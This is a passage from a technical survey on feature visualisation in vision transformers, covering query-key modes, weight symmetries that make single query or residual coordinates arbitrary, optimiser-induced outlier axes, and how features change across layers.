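The wide-model half of the experiment needs no new training, because ViT-B/16 already has 3,072 neurons per block. If random directions there gave noise while neurons gave readable images, width alone could not be enough to make images readable.

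### Images from block outputs

Block outputs in ViT-B/16 have 768 coordinates and no nonlinearity of their own, so by either explanation they should be hard to visualise. But Zhu and Cangelosi report structured images for them, from fabric-like dots and stripes in the first two layers to image-wide patterns in layer 5. They interpret the layer 5 patterns as a sign of "latent object-level abstractions", though they also find the transformer's features harder for people to interpret than those of convolutional networks. They published images for only the first five of the 12 layers and expect deeper layers to be less readable.

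Badger's web page *Transformer and Mixer Features* shows similar images for ViT-B/32, which uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and for the larger ViT-L/16. The targets are coordinates of the feed-forward module's output, after the second matrix has reduced it to the width of the stream. Badger minimises the distance between the chosen activations $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ and a large constant $C$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |C - z_i| = nC - \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \qquad \text{while every } z_i < C.$$

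Since $nC$ is fixed, this is the same as maximising the sum of the activations. After each step, the software blurs the image and shifts it at random. Badger finds that a coordinate in an early block responds to a characteristic pattern, and that the patterns become more abstract and complex in deeper blocks.

| Work | Target | Constraints on the image | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
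| Ghiasi and colleagues | Queries, keys, values, attention inputs and feed-forward neurons | Total variation penalty, shifts, colour changes, added noise | By eye, often with dataset examples and activation maps |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | Coordinates of the stream after a block | Fourier parameterisation, random shifts, scalings and rotations | By eye |
| *Transformer and Mixer Features* | Coordinates of the feed-forward module's output | Blurring and random shifts | By eye |

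These results contradict Ghiasi and colleagues less than they seem to. The input to a block's attention module is the previous block's output after normalisation, so it is nearly the same as the target Zhu and Cangelosi used. Ghiasi and colleagues also got roughly meaningful images for that input in early layers. They did not get them in deeper layers, for which Zhu and Cangelosi show no results.

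Badger's images cover deeper blocks, but Badger looks only for a distinct pattern, whereas Ghiasi and colleagues look for content that a person can name and compare with photographs. A swirling texture would meet only Badger's standard. The constraints on the optimisation also differ, and none of the three works includes a test of another's method on the same coordinate. Blurring and the Fourier parameterisation both favour smooth shapes, so some of the apparent structure may come from these constraints.

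A distinct pattern is also weak evidence that a coordinate has a meaning of its own. Almost any direction in an early layer may respond most to some texture, and neither Zhu and Cangelosi nor Badger shows images for random directions for comparison. In BERT, the sentences that most activated random directions were as consistent as those for single coordinates. Ghiasi and colleagues note that skip connections carry a coordinate's activation from one layer to the next, so images for the same coordinate at neighbouring depths can look alike. Similar images across several layers are therefore not independent evidence.

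*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* gives less favourable evidence about these coordinates. In its blind ratings, raw neurons, which were coordinates of the residual stream, scored below sparse autoencoder latents. The raters saw strongly activating photographs and patches, not optimised images, so a single coordinate might be hard to read even with a better optimiser.

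### Maximising the match between a query and a key

A query affects the network only through its dot products with keys, so the match between the two may be a better target than a coordinate of either. For the normalised stream vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ of two patches, the score before scaling and softmax is

$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top W_q^\top W_k\, x_j.$$

Pan and colleagues split this score into separate parts with a singular value decomposition of the matrix $W_q^\top W_k$. For a head of 64 dimensions it gives

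$$s_{ij} = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \sigma_n\,(x_i \cdot u_n)(x_j \cdot v_n).$$

Each part, or mode, pairs a direction $u_n$ for the query patch with a direction $v_n$ for the key patch. If the patches' projections onto these directions are 3 and 2 and $\sigma_n$ is 4, the mode adds 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 to the score. Pan and colleagues coloured natural images by these projections and found that many modes link related objects, parts of one object, or foreground and background. Attention therefore contains readable structure even where single coordinates give noise. But the modes leave out the learned offsets that many models add to queries and keys, and an offset in the query can favour certain keys whatever the image shows at the query patch.

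Other work also studies queries and keys together. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots them in a shared map and finds heads in vision transformers that group patches by hue and brightness. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds that attention scores in large language models are high when features of the query and the key align in a low-dimensional subspace. A single head may still be too small a unit to study. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that studying heads one at a time gives an incomplete account of a computation spread over several heads.

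None of these methods optimises an image. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) does use gradients to increase query-key scores, but its purpose is to test how easily a small patch can mislead a vision transformer, not to find out what a head detects. Its analysis gives a reason to target these scores rather than the attention weights that softmax computes from them. In the first six layers of several vision transformers, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values, so an optimiser that targets the weights may make little progress.

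No systematic study seems to have used this target for feature visualisation. Ottlik describes an informal attempt on a small DeiT model in an undated set of slides, *Further Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Models*. He or she chose a head, a query patch and a key patch, and maximised the score between the two patches. Ottlik calls the results "weird" and says it was hard to tell which part of the image came from the query side and which from the key side.

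The formula suggests why. The optimiser can raise the score by changing either patch, through any of the 64 modes. Even a single mode has two solutions, because projections of −3 and −2 give the same product as 3 and 2. An image may therefore combine several unrelated matches.

Ottlik proposes optimising the key patch for a given query patch as a next step. If the query comes from a photograph and stays fixed, the score becomes

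$$s_{ij} = (W_k^\top q_i) \cdot x_j,$$

which is the projection of the key patch's stream vector on a known direction. The ordinary recipe applies to such a target. But attention depends on how a key compares with the others, and raising every score by 5 would leave all the weights unchanged. A better target would therefore be the score for the chosen patch minus the average score of the other patches. Repeating the run with queries from different photographs would show whether the head looks for the same content each time.

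## Why a single coordinate has meaning in some modules and not in others

A programmer can replace each coordinate of a query with a mixture of several coordinates and adjust the keys to match without changing the network's outputs. This doesn't work for feed-forward neurons, because a nonlinearity acts on each one separately. This difference, which doesn't depend on layer width, may help explain why the standard recipe produced noise for queries, keys and values but readable images for feed-forward neurons.

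*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) states the general rule that a quantity is a property of the parameters and not of the model if rewriting the weights can change it without changing the model's function. To apply the rule to feature visualisation, we need to know which rewrites each module allows.

### Mixing the coordinates of queries, keys and values

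An attention head uses queries and keys only through their dot products. Let $M$ be any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo, and replace every query and key in the head by

$$q' = Mq, \qquad k' = M^{-\top}k,$$

where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $M$ with rows and columns swapped. The match between them stays the same:

$$q' \cdot k' = q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} k = q \cdot k.$$

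To make the change permanent, the programmer stores $MW_q$ and $M^{-\top}W_k$ in place of the old matrices. As *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) explains, the learned offsets that many models add to queries and keys must also be multiplied by $M$ and $M^{-\top}$ respectively.

Take a head with only two dimensions, where $q = (2, 1)$, $k = (1, 3)$ and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

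The original match is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. The new vectors $q' = (3, 1)$ and $k' = (1, 2)$ have the same match, 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5.

The first query coordinate has gone from 2 to 3 because it is now the sum of the two old coordinates. If the old first coordinate responded to grass and the second to fur, a visualisation of the first coordinate would show grass before the change and some blend of grass and fur after it. The network would still give the same output for every photograph. The old first coordinate can still be read along the direction (1, −1), since the dot product of $q'$ with (1, −1) is 3 − 1 = 2. Since the first row of $M$ can be any list of numbers except all zeros, the first of a head's 64 query coordinates can become any mixture of the 64.

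Multiplying a head's values by an invertible matrix $N$ and its output matrix by $N^{-1}$ also leaves the head's output unchanged. Attention adds up values from different patches, while $N$ mixes the coordinates within each patch, so the two operations can happen in either order and $N^{-1}$ cancels $N$.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier theorem that, for almost all weights, these changes and reordering the heads are the only ones that preserve an attention module's output. The paper shows that this still holds when the model adds sinusoidal position vectors to its input. ViT-B/16 uses learned position vectors, but it also adds them before the first attention module, so the same reasoning applies.

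Many recent language models use rotary position embeddings instead, which restrict $M$. The model splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. A rewrite then has to preserve the match at every distance between two tokens. In the example, doubling the first query coordinate and halving the first key coordinate gives (4, 1) and (0.5, 3), whose match is still 5. But at a distance where the key is turned by 90 degrees relative to the query, the original match is −5 and the rewritten one is −11.5.

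Tran and colleagues prove that with rotary embeddings, the only changes to queries and keys that preserve a head's output are rotating each pair of coordinates and rescaling the pair as a whole. In a head of 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64 for queries and keys, while values still have 4,096. Each pair therefore has a meaning that its individual coordinates lack. The pair's length, $\sqrt{q_1^2 + q_2^2}$, would be a better target than either coordinate, because these changes can only multiply it by a constant, so the same image still maximises it.

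Some language models also share one set of keys and values across several query heads. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that heads that share keys must use the same $M$.

### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream allows fewer changes because each module normalises the stream vector before using it. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its numbers, which depends only on the vector's length. A rotation $R$ keeps lengths the same, so it can pass through this step. The programmer rotates every patch's starting vector and then changes all the matrices that write to the stream or read from it:

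$$W_{\text{write}}' = R\,W_{\text{write}}, \qquad W_{\text{read}}' = W_{\text{read}}R^\top.$$

Each module then receives the same input as before, since $W_{\text{read}}R^\top R z = W_{\text{read}}z$.

RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, which would single out the axes. But the model always multiplies the result by a matrix next, so the programmer can multiply each column of that matrix by the matching gain and set the gains to one.

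Suppose the stream vector is (3, 4) and a neuron reads it with weights (2, 1), which gives 10. The rotation

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the vector into (5, 0) and the weights into (2, −1), which again gives 10. Both vectors have length 5, so normalisation treats them alike. The neuron's input is the same, but the second stream coordinate, which was the larger of the two, is now zero.

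LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which restricts the rotation slightly. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, shows that the rotation must leave the direction in which all coordinates are equal unchanged. In a stream of 768 dimensions, this lowers the number of free parameters in $R$ from 294,528 to 293,761. Skip connections impose a stronger restriction because they carry the stream vector past every module. Every block must therefore use the same $R$, whereas each head can have its own $M$.

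Van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant parameters in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. ViT-B/16 has the same number of blocks and heads and the same widths, so the count applies to it too. About 80 per cent of this redundancy comes from the heads.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) leaves normalisation out of its list of exact symmetries, partly because real implementations add a small constant before dividing. The constant matters if someone rescales the residual stream but not if they rotate it, because rotation doesn't change the length to which the constant is added. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this on a trained language model with 200 million parameters that used RMSNorm with a single gain, and found that random rotations changed its test loss far less than training from a different random seed did.

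### Why feed-forward neurons cannot mix

We can apply the matrix $M$ from the query example to two ReLU neurons before their nonlinearity. Suppose one image gives them the sums (2, −1) and another gives (3, −2). ReLU normally turns these into (2, 0) and (3, 0), so the rest of the network can distinguish the images. If $M$ acts first, the sums become (1, −1) and (1, −2). ReLU then turns both into (1, 0), and no later matrix can recover the difference.

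*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), lists the weight changes that still leave the network's output the same. One is to reorder the neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights. Another, with ReLU, is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. GELU doesn't allow this, because doubling its input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from 0.84 to 1.95. Rescaling a ReLU neuron has little effect on its visualisation. The same input still activates it most, and the activation ratio stays the same because both activations change by the same factor.

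| Activations | Changes that leave the network's output intact | Consequence for a single coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys, with positions added to the input | Any invertible matrix, chosen separately for each head | It can become any mixture |
| Queries and keys, with rotary embeddings | Turning and rescaling each pair of coordinates | Only the pair is fixed |
| Values | Any invertible matrix, chosen separately for each head | It can become any mixture |
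| Residual stream, with RMSNorm | Any rotation shared by all blocks | It can become any direction |
| Residual stream, with LayerNorm | Shared rotations that leave the all-equal direction alone | It can become almost any direction |
| Feed-forward neurons, with GELU | Reordering | It keeps its meaning under a new number |
| Feed-forward neurons, with ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling | It keeps its meaning, though its scale may change |

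This supports the nonlinearity explanation over the width explanation. Increasing a head's query dimensions from 64 to 256 would give it more dimensions to mix, but it would still have no preferred coordinates.

The argument implies that the architecture gives a single query coordinate no more meaning than a random mixture of all 64. Gradient ascent might still find a clear image for such a mixture, so the argument doesn't predict noise. A researcher could test this by visualising a head's query coordinates before and after applying a random $M$. If the images were clearer before, training must have given the original coordinates some meaning of their own.

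### Preferred coordinates do not remove superposition

Preferred coordinates make it useful for a feature to line up with a single neuron, but there may still be more features than neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three rare features. Feature A activates the first neuron, B activates the second, and C activates both, always at a strength of 1. Later units can read out all three:

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - n_1), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1).$$

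When only one feature is present, its readout is 1 and the other two are 0. The scheme fails only when A and B occur together, because the activations are then (1, 1), the same as for C.

The first neuron responds to both A and C, even though no rotation can mix it with the second. Gradient ascent on the first neuron may therefore produce A, C or a blend of the two. A fixed axis ensures that a visualisation describes the network's function, but it does not ensure that the visualisation shows a single feature.

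### Axes that training creates

Although the architecture allows the residual stream to be rotated, training can still favour particular axes. Tim Dettmers found that in large language models, certain coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. This would be surprising if the axes were arbitrary, because a feature along a random direction in a stream of 1,280 dimensions would typically contribute only about 3 per cent of its length to any one coordinate.

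Elhage and colleagues found the same effect in their model, which had a stream of that width. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6. They also measured kurtosis, which shows how much a few extreme values dominate a list. It is calculated by subtracting the mean from each value, then dividing the average fourth power of the results by the square of their average square. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while a list with a single 20 and 1,279 values split about equally between 1 and −1 has a kurtosis of about 73. The kurtosis of the model's stream vectors was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values were tied to the original axes.

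They then looked for the cause:

- They replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that treats all axes alike. The extremes remained and were, if anything, slightly stronger.
- They trained a model with one fixed random rotation between the stream and all its modules. Kurtosis in the stream fell to 3, but the extremes reappeared in the coordinates that the modules used for their computations.
- They trained another model with a different rotation at every point where a module reads or writes. It performed as well as the original, and the extremes almost disappeared.

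The last result shows that the model can work well without preferred stream coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed these coordinates to the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's step separately. On the first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, so a gradient of (3, 4) gives a step along (1, 1). If we first rotate the gradient to (5, 0), Adam moves only the first weight, and rotating that step back gives a step along (3, 4) instead. Adam's update therefore depends on the axes, whereas plain gradient descent would move along (3, 4) in both cases.

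Later work supports this explanation. The forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a language model with 12 million parameters developed outlier coordinates when trained with Adam but had no preferred stream coordinates when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that kurtosis grew less with a lower learning rate or with settings that made Adam adapt less to individual weights.

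*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) describes a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that has no extreme activation outliers. Its training used Muon, an optimiser that doesn't favour individual axes, but also changed the normalisation and the token embeddings, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser.

For feature visualisation, these findings show only that some stream coordinates have unusual statistics. A coordinate with extreme values need not detect anything a person could name. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, only 2 to 5 per cent of coordinates were outliers in a typical layer. Adam also scales the update to each weight in the query and key matrices separately, so it might create preferred axes inside heads too. A simple test would be to measure the kurtosis of queries and keys before and after a random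 rotation.

Yao and colleagues accept that a researcher can study one trained network, and that its coordinates are facts about that network. But they point out that anyone who wants to generalise from those coordinates must first show that the pattern recurs across random seeds and training runs.

### Targets that survive a change of coordinates

The score between a query and a key is unchanged by every rewrite in the table, so it is a suitable target. With a fixed query, the target is the key patch's projection on $W_k^\top q$, and this direction also survives:

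$$(M^{-\top}W_k)^\top Mq = W_k^\top M^{-1}Mq = W_k^\top q.$$

The rewrite doesn't change the target as a function of the pixels, so it doesn't change the gradient either. Gradient ascent from the same noise, with the same random transformations, would therefore produce the same image before and after the rewrite, apart from rounding errors. If the target were a single query coordinate, the two images would generally differ.

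The singular vectors that Pan and colleagues extract from the combined matrix $W_q^\top W_k$ are another option. As they point out, $M$ cancels inside this matrix, so the head's modes stay the same:

$$(MW_q)^\top(M^{-\top}W_k) = W_q^\top W_k.$$

If we rotate the stream, each mode's directions $u_n$ and $v_n$ rotate with it, and every patch's projection on them stays the same.

Singular vectors still depend on some conventions. Reversing the signs of $u_n$ and $v_n$ together leaves the combined matrix unchanged, so each mode has two equally valid versions. When two modes have the same strength $\sigma_n$, any rotation that mixes them is equally valid. Folding the normalisation's gains into $W_q$ and $W_k$ changes the combined matrix and usually its singular vectors, but not the network's function. Pan and colleagues used the stream vector after the complete LayerNorm, so they left the gains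 outside the matrix. With rotary embeddings, a different rotation comes between $W_q$ and $W_k$ for each distance between tokens, so there is no single set of modes.

*Beyond Components* (2025) includes the offsets that these modes leave out by adding a constant 1 to the input and an extra row or column for the offsets to the matrix. It applies the same decomposition to $W_O W_V$, the product of a head's output and value matrices. Rewriting the values with $N$ doesn't change this product, so its singular vectors are better targets than single value coordinates.

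### What the query-key modes contain

Pan and colleagues studied 16 vision transformers from six families. To find out whether patches attend to similar patches, they compared the two directions in each mode and averaged the result over a layer, giving stronger modes more weight:

$$\bar c = \frac{\sum_n \sigma_n\,(u_n \cdot v_n)}{\sum_n \sigma_n}.$$

A value of 1 would mean that patches attend to patches that share their features, and 0 that they attend to patches with unrelated features. The average was high in early layers and generally fell with depth, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models. In several others, including the DINO and DeiT models, it rose again in the last few layers. A separate test on photographs with one odd object among many similar ones gave a compatible result. In most models, early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object, while deeper layers attended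 more to the background and to other objects.

The ImageNet validation photographs with the highest product of query and key projections for a mode indicate what that mode detects. In a ViT-B/16 trained with DINO, one mode in layer 6 links an animal's face on the query side with its eyes, nose and mouth on the key side. Another in layer 8 links a fish in someone's hand with the person holding it, and one in layer 10 links the background with food.

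These examples were selected, so random pairs of directions from the same layer would be a useful baseline. If images optimised for $u_n$ or $v_n$ were clear while the head's raw coordinates still gave noise under the same settings, the choice of coordinates would be the likely cause of the noise.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* uses the same singular vectors, so it adds nothing to the symmetry argument. Its contribution is to separate what a patch shows from where it is. For each layer, it splits a patch's vector into three parts:

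$$z_p(x) = \mu + \mu_p + c_p(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all images and positions, $\mu_p$ is the difference between the average at position $p$ and $\mu$, and $c_p(x)$ is the remainder, which depends on the image. As a check, linear classifiers could not recover a patch's position from the remainder better than chance. Projecting each part onto $u_n$ and $v_n$ shows whether a mode depends mainly on position or content.

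The analysis used 5,000 ImageNet images with a supervised ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 model of similar size. Interactions involving content accounted for most of the attention scores in both models, but some modes dealt almost entirely with position. This matters for visualisation because changing the pixels cannot change $\mu$ or $\mu_p$. If a patch's projection on $u_n$ is 5 and 4.5 of that comes from its position, the optimiser starts with only 0.5 that depends on the image. A researcher could use the decomposition to choose modes dominated by content before optimising. Choosing only the strongest modes would be risky, since the weak ones also increasingly carry content in DINOv2's deeper layers.

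### Directions learned from activations

A direction that a researcher learns from the residual stream, such as a sparse autoencoder latent, also keeps its meaning when the stream is rotated, provided the direction is rotated with it. The space of latents has preferred coordinates because, as Yao and colleagues explain, the sparsity penalty acts on each latent separately. Mixing latents would generally change the penalty, but reordering them would not.

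Learning directions from queries or keys is less safe. A sparse autoencoder minimises the squared error of its reconstruction, and Yao and colleagues show that only rotations and reflections preserve this error in every case. Suppose the reconstruction of a key is off by 1 in each of two coordinates, so the squared error is 2. If a programmer doubles the first key coordinate and halves the matching query coordinate, the network still computes the same function, but the squared error rises to 4 + 1 = 5. An autoencoder trained on the rewritten keys would put more weight on the first coordinate and could learn different latents. Rotating the residual stream, by contrast, would leave a squared error of 2 unchanged.

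## What changes from early layers to late ones

A feed-forward neuron in block 11 of ViT-B/16 depends on the pixels through nine more blocks than one in block 2, although both belong to the same type of module and have preferred coordinates. The extra blocks compute more abstract features, mix information between patches and can change the scale of the activations. Each of these changes affects what a visualisation looks like or how far it can be trusted.

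### From edges to objects

Ghiasi and colleagues found that the images optimised for feed-forward neurons in ViT-B/32 progress steadily from edges and textures in early blocks to parts of objects in later ones and whole objects in the last ones. Convolutional networks have a similar progression. Results from studies of sparse autoencoder latents, which used natural images instead of optimised ones, are consistent with this.

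*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports hand-made labels for 200 latents in every layer of three vision transformers, about 6,600 in all. Early latents mostly detect colours, lines and other small patterns within a patch. One responds to L-shaped corners, but not when the corner is split between patches. A latent from a deeper layer responds to the foreheads of many different animals. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports colours and simple textures in the early layers of a large CLIP model, objects in the middle and whole scenes towards the end.

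In the blind ratings for the residual replacement model, features in early and late layers were generally rated easier to read than those in middle layers, so difficulty doesn't rise steadily with depth. Some middle-layer latents responded to things like vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects, which are hard to recognise from a few examples, while a late neuron for shopping carts is easier to name.

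Images for attention inputs became harder to read in deeper layers, and only those from early layers were roughly meaningful. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that early layers represent few features, while deeper layers represent many more in the same 768 coordinates. However, they did not count the features, and the greater difficulty of optimising deeper targets could also explain the change.

### Longer paths and larger activations

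The gradient for a late target passes back through more attention and feed-forward modules than the gradient for an early one. Vision transformers are known for noisy gradients, which also caused trouble for the residual replacement model, which uses gradients to estimate how latents affect one another. Removing and rescaling some of the backward paths raised a score from 74 to 94 per cent for the supervised ViT, where the score measures how well a small set of latents reproduces the model's output. It is not known whether the same correction would improve optimised images.

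In later layers, more of the image also affects each patch. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured how far away, on average, each attention head gathers information. The lowest layers had both local and global heads, while all heads in the highest layers were global. Large models trained only on ImageNet did not learn local attention even in the lowest layers, so the locality of early features depends partly on the training data.

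Activation scales can also differ between layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) found that the residual stream vectors of the language model Gemma 2 grow longer with depth. An activation of 20 may therefore be unusually large in one layer and ordinary in another.

The same weight on the smoothness penalty can produce noisier images in late layers just because activations there are larger. Suppose that smoothing an image reduces the penalty by 5 and lowers any target's activation by a fifth. An early target with an activation of 10 loses 2, so the smooth image scores higher. A late target with an activation of 100 loses 20, so the noisy image scores higher. Dividing each target by the activation of its best dataset example would make the penalty comparable across layers. The growth of the residual stream affects feed-forward neurons less, because normalisation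 removes the stream's overall scale before it reaches them, but their activations can still have different ranges.

### Mixing in the last layer

Activation maps appear to stay tied to places in the image until the last layer, even though every patch can receive information from every other patch from the first block on. Ghiasi and colleagues tested this by taking the images that most activate each neuron, blacking out every patch where the neuron's activation was 0.5 or less, and then blacking out a growing share of the remaining patches. If each patch's activation depends mainly on its own content, covering 30 per cent of the active patches should leave about 70 per cent of them active. They found this proportional decline in every layer except the last.

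In the last layer, the activation map of the shopping cart neuron is almost uniform across the photograph. Two experiments on ViT-B/16 suggest why. In the first, Ghiasi and colleagues kept the class token, whose final vector the classifier normally reads, separate from the patches for the first 11 layers, so the patches attended only to one another. At the twelfth layer, they inserted a class-token vector computed without any image, so the token could gather information about the photograph only there. In the second, they left the network intact but applied its classifier, without retraining it, to the final vector of one patch at a time.

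| Set-up on ViT-B/16 | Correct class ranked first, % | Correct class in top five, % |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 84.20 | 97.16 |
| Class token isolated until the last layer | 78.61 | 94.18 |
| Classifier reads one patch, average over positions | 75.75 | 90.99 |
| Classifier reads one patch, best position | 80.16 | 95.65 |

The network can gather most of the information needed for classification in the last layer, and it spreads that information to nearly all patches. The final vector of a patch that shows only grass may be enough to identify a dog elsewhere in the picture.

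A patch-by-patch map of a last-layer neuron's activation therefore does not reliably show where the relevant content is. The same is true for an optimised image, where a single cart in one corner could raise the neuron's activation at every patch. To locate the cause, a researcher could cover different parts of the image and measure how much the total activation falls.

Some patches can also mislead in earlier layers. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) describes patches in large, well-trained models whose vectors are unusually long. In DINOv2, a classifier given one such vector identified the image's class far more accurately than one given an ordinary patch's vector. These patches tend to lie on plain background, and they lose information about their own content. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of neurons that write very large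 values to a few patches.

A bright spot on an empty sky may therefore reflect the whole image, and a few such patches could dominate a target summed over all patches. Registers are extra tokens that give the model a separate place to store global information, but according to *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026), they may not be enough in larger models. Comparing the lengths of the patch vectors is an easy way to check for the problem.

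### Why successive layers can look alike

Images for the same stream coordinate can look alike in neighbouring layers because the skip connection copies the coordinate forward. If $z_i$ is its value before a block and $\Delta_i$ is what the block adds, then

$$z_i^{\text{next}}(x) = z_i(x) + \Delta_i(x), \qquad \nabla_x z_i^{\text{next}} = \nabla_x z_i + \nabla_x \Delta_i.$$

Suppose brightening a pixel raises $z_i$ by 0.10 and $\Delta_i$ by 0.01. The gradient for that pixel is then 0.10 before the block and 0.11 after it. If the other pixels behave similarly, the optimiser takes nearly the same path both times and produces nearly the same image, so the second image mostly repeats the first measurement.

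The same applies to attention inputs, which are normalised residual stream vectors, but not to feed-forward neurons, because neuron 40 in one block has no special connection to neuron 40 in the next.

Raghu and colleagues measured how much the skip connections carry by dividing the length of the copied vector by the length of the module's output. The ratio was much higher in ViT-B/16 than in a convolutional ResNet. It was higher in the second half of the network for patches and in the first half for the class token. When they trained models without the skip connections in one block, the layers before that block had very little in common with those after it. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) adds that late layers change the residual stream mostly along a small set of shared directions, so resemblance between late layers is especially weak evidence.

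Maximising $\Delta_i$ alone would be a better test. If the resulting image shows the same content as the image for $z_i$, the block itself is adding to the coordinate when that content is present. The two results still aren't fully independent, because the block computes $\Delta_i$ from the same stream.

### Matching features across layers

The latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer are in an arbitrary order, so researchers have to match latents between layers before they can follow a feature through the network. Most work on this matching uses language models.

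One way to trace features across layers is to match latents that are active on the same tokens. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, recorded the latents of GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed on if its activations correlated at 0.95 or above with those of a latent in the next layer. A feature for panic and fear lasted from the first layer to the sixth, but more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80 per cent did so in late layers. Some features became more specific. For example, one latent responds to the word "evidence" in general, and a related latent two layers later responds to evidence in court.

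Balagansky and colleagues instead compared the directions that latents write to the residual stream in Gemma 2. They first multiplied each direction by its latent's activation threshold, because thresholds grow with the stream. A language model judged whether the descriptions of matched latents had the same meaning. Almost no matches did before the tenth layer. From the tenth layer on, similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. The early failures may come from the autoencoders, since the number of active latents varied widely between early layers.

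In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky et al. (2025) looked for the source of each active latent in Gemma 2 2B. If its closest match in the previous layer's stream was active on the same token, the feature had probably been carried over; if only the closest match in the feed-forward output was active, it was probably new. After layer 18, fewer new features appeared and most came from the previous layer. The GPT-2 result relied on a much stricter test, a correlation of 0.95 rather than activity on the same token, and on a different model, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

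A late feature can depend on earlier features whose directions are not close to its own, so a visualisation of it need not resemble any of theirs. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) removed individual feed-forward latents from Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured the change in latents of the stream after the same layer. They found 38,125 strong effects that depended on both a latent already in the stream and one from the feed-forward module. In 88 per cent of these cases, neither latent had a direction close to that of the affected latent (a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more). In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 54 per cent.

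### What a layer keeps of the image

Feature inversion tries to reconstruct a particular photograph from the activations it causes. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024), Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues trained a separate inverse network for each stage of a model. To reconstruct an image from a late stage, they ran these networks in reverse order, each recovering the input to its stage.

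Reconstructions from the end of ViT-B/16's 12 blocks still preserved shapes, positions and colours, including the colours of objects that the researchers had repainted. The original ViT classified 60 per cent of these reconstructions correctly, compared with 84 per cent of reconstructions from the initial patch vectors. The inverse network for the final block also produced recognisable images from the activations of intermediate blocks, which suggests that the stream changes gradually.

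By contrast, reconstructions from the later stages of DETR, a transformer that detects objects, showed a green stop sign as red and changed the poses of people and animals. Rathjens and colleagues attribute this largely to the convolutional network that processes the image before DETR's transformer. When they removed the convolutional network's upper blocks, the reconstructions became more faithful. The loss of detail in DETR is therefore not a general effect of depth in transformers.

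They also replaced 20 per cent of ViT's patch vectors with noise before the first block. In images reconstructed from the final block, the noise stayed within the corresponding patches. This result qualifies Ghiasi and colleagues' conclusion that all patches contain roughly the same information after the last layer. The vectors may share information about the class and still keep local detail, since each has 768 numbers, enough to encode both.

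Raghu and colleagues had also found that patches remain localised in the final block. New classifiers they trained on single patches of ViT-B/32, with ten images per class, had poor accuracy. Ghiasi and colleagues used the model's existing classifier, which may find class information that a new one cannot learn from so few examples. The models were also trained differently, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

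Inversion shows what a trained inverse network can recover from a whole layer, not what any one neuron responds to. A late neuron's optimised image may show a generic bird even though the layer still contains information about the colour of the bird in a particular photograph. The inverse network has also learned what photographs usually look like, so some of the recovered detail may be a plausible guess.

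### A transfer test between layers

Cross-layer matches offer a way to test an optimised image on a part of the network that it was not optimised for. Let A be a latent in an early layer and B its match in a later one. The test has four steps:

1. Match A and B by their activations on natural images, and check that suppressing A lowers B.
2. Optimise an image $x_A$ for A, and collect the photographs that activate A most.
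3. Run $x_A$, these photographs and a set of random photographs through the network.
4. Compare B's activation on $x_A$ with its activations on the photographs.

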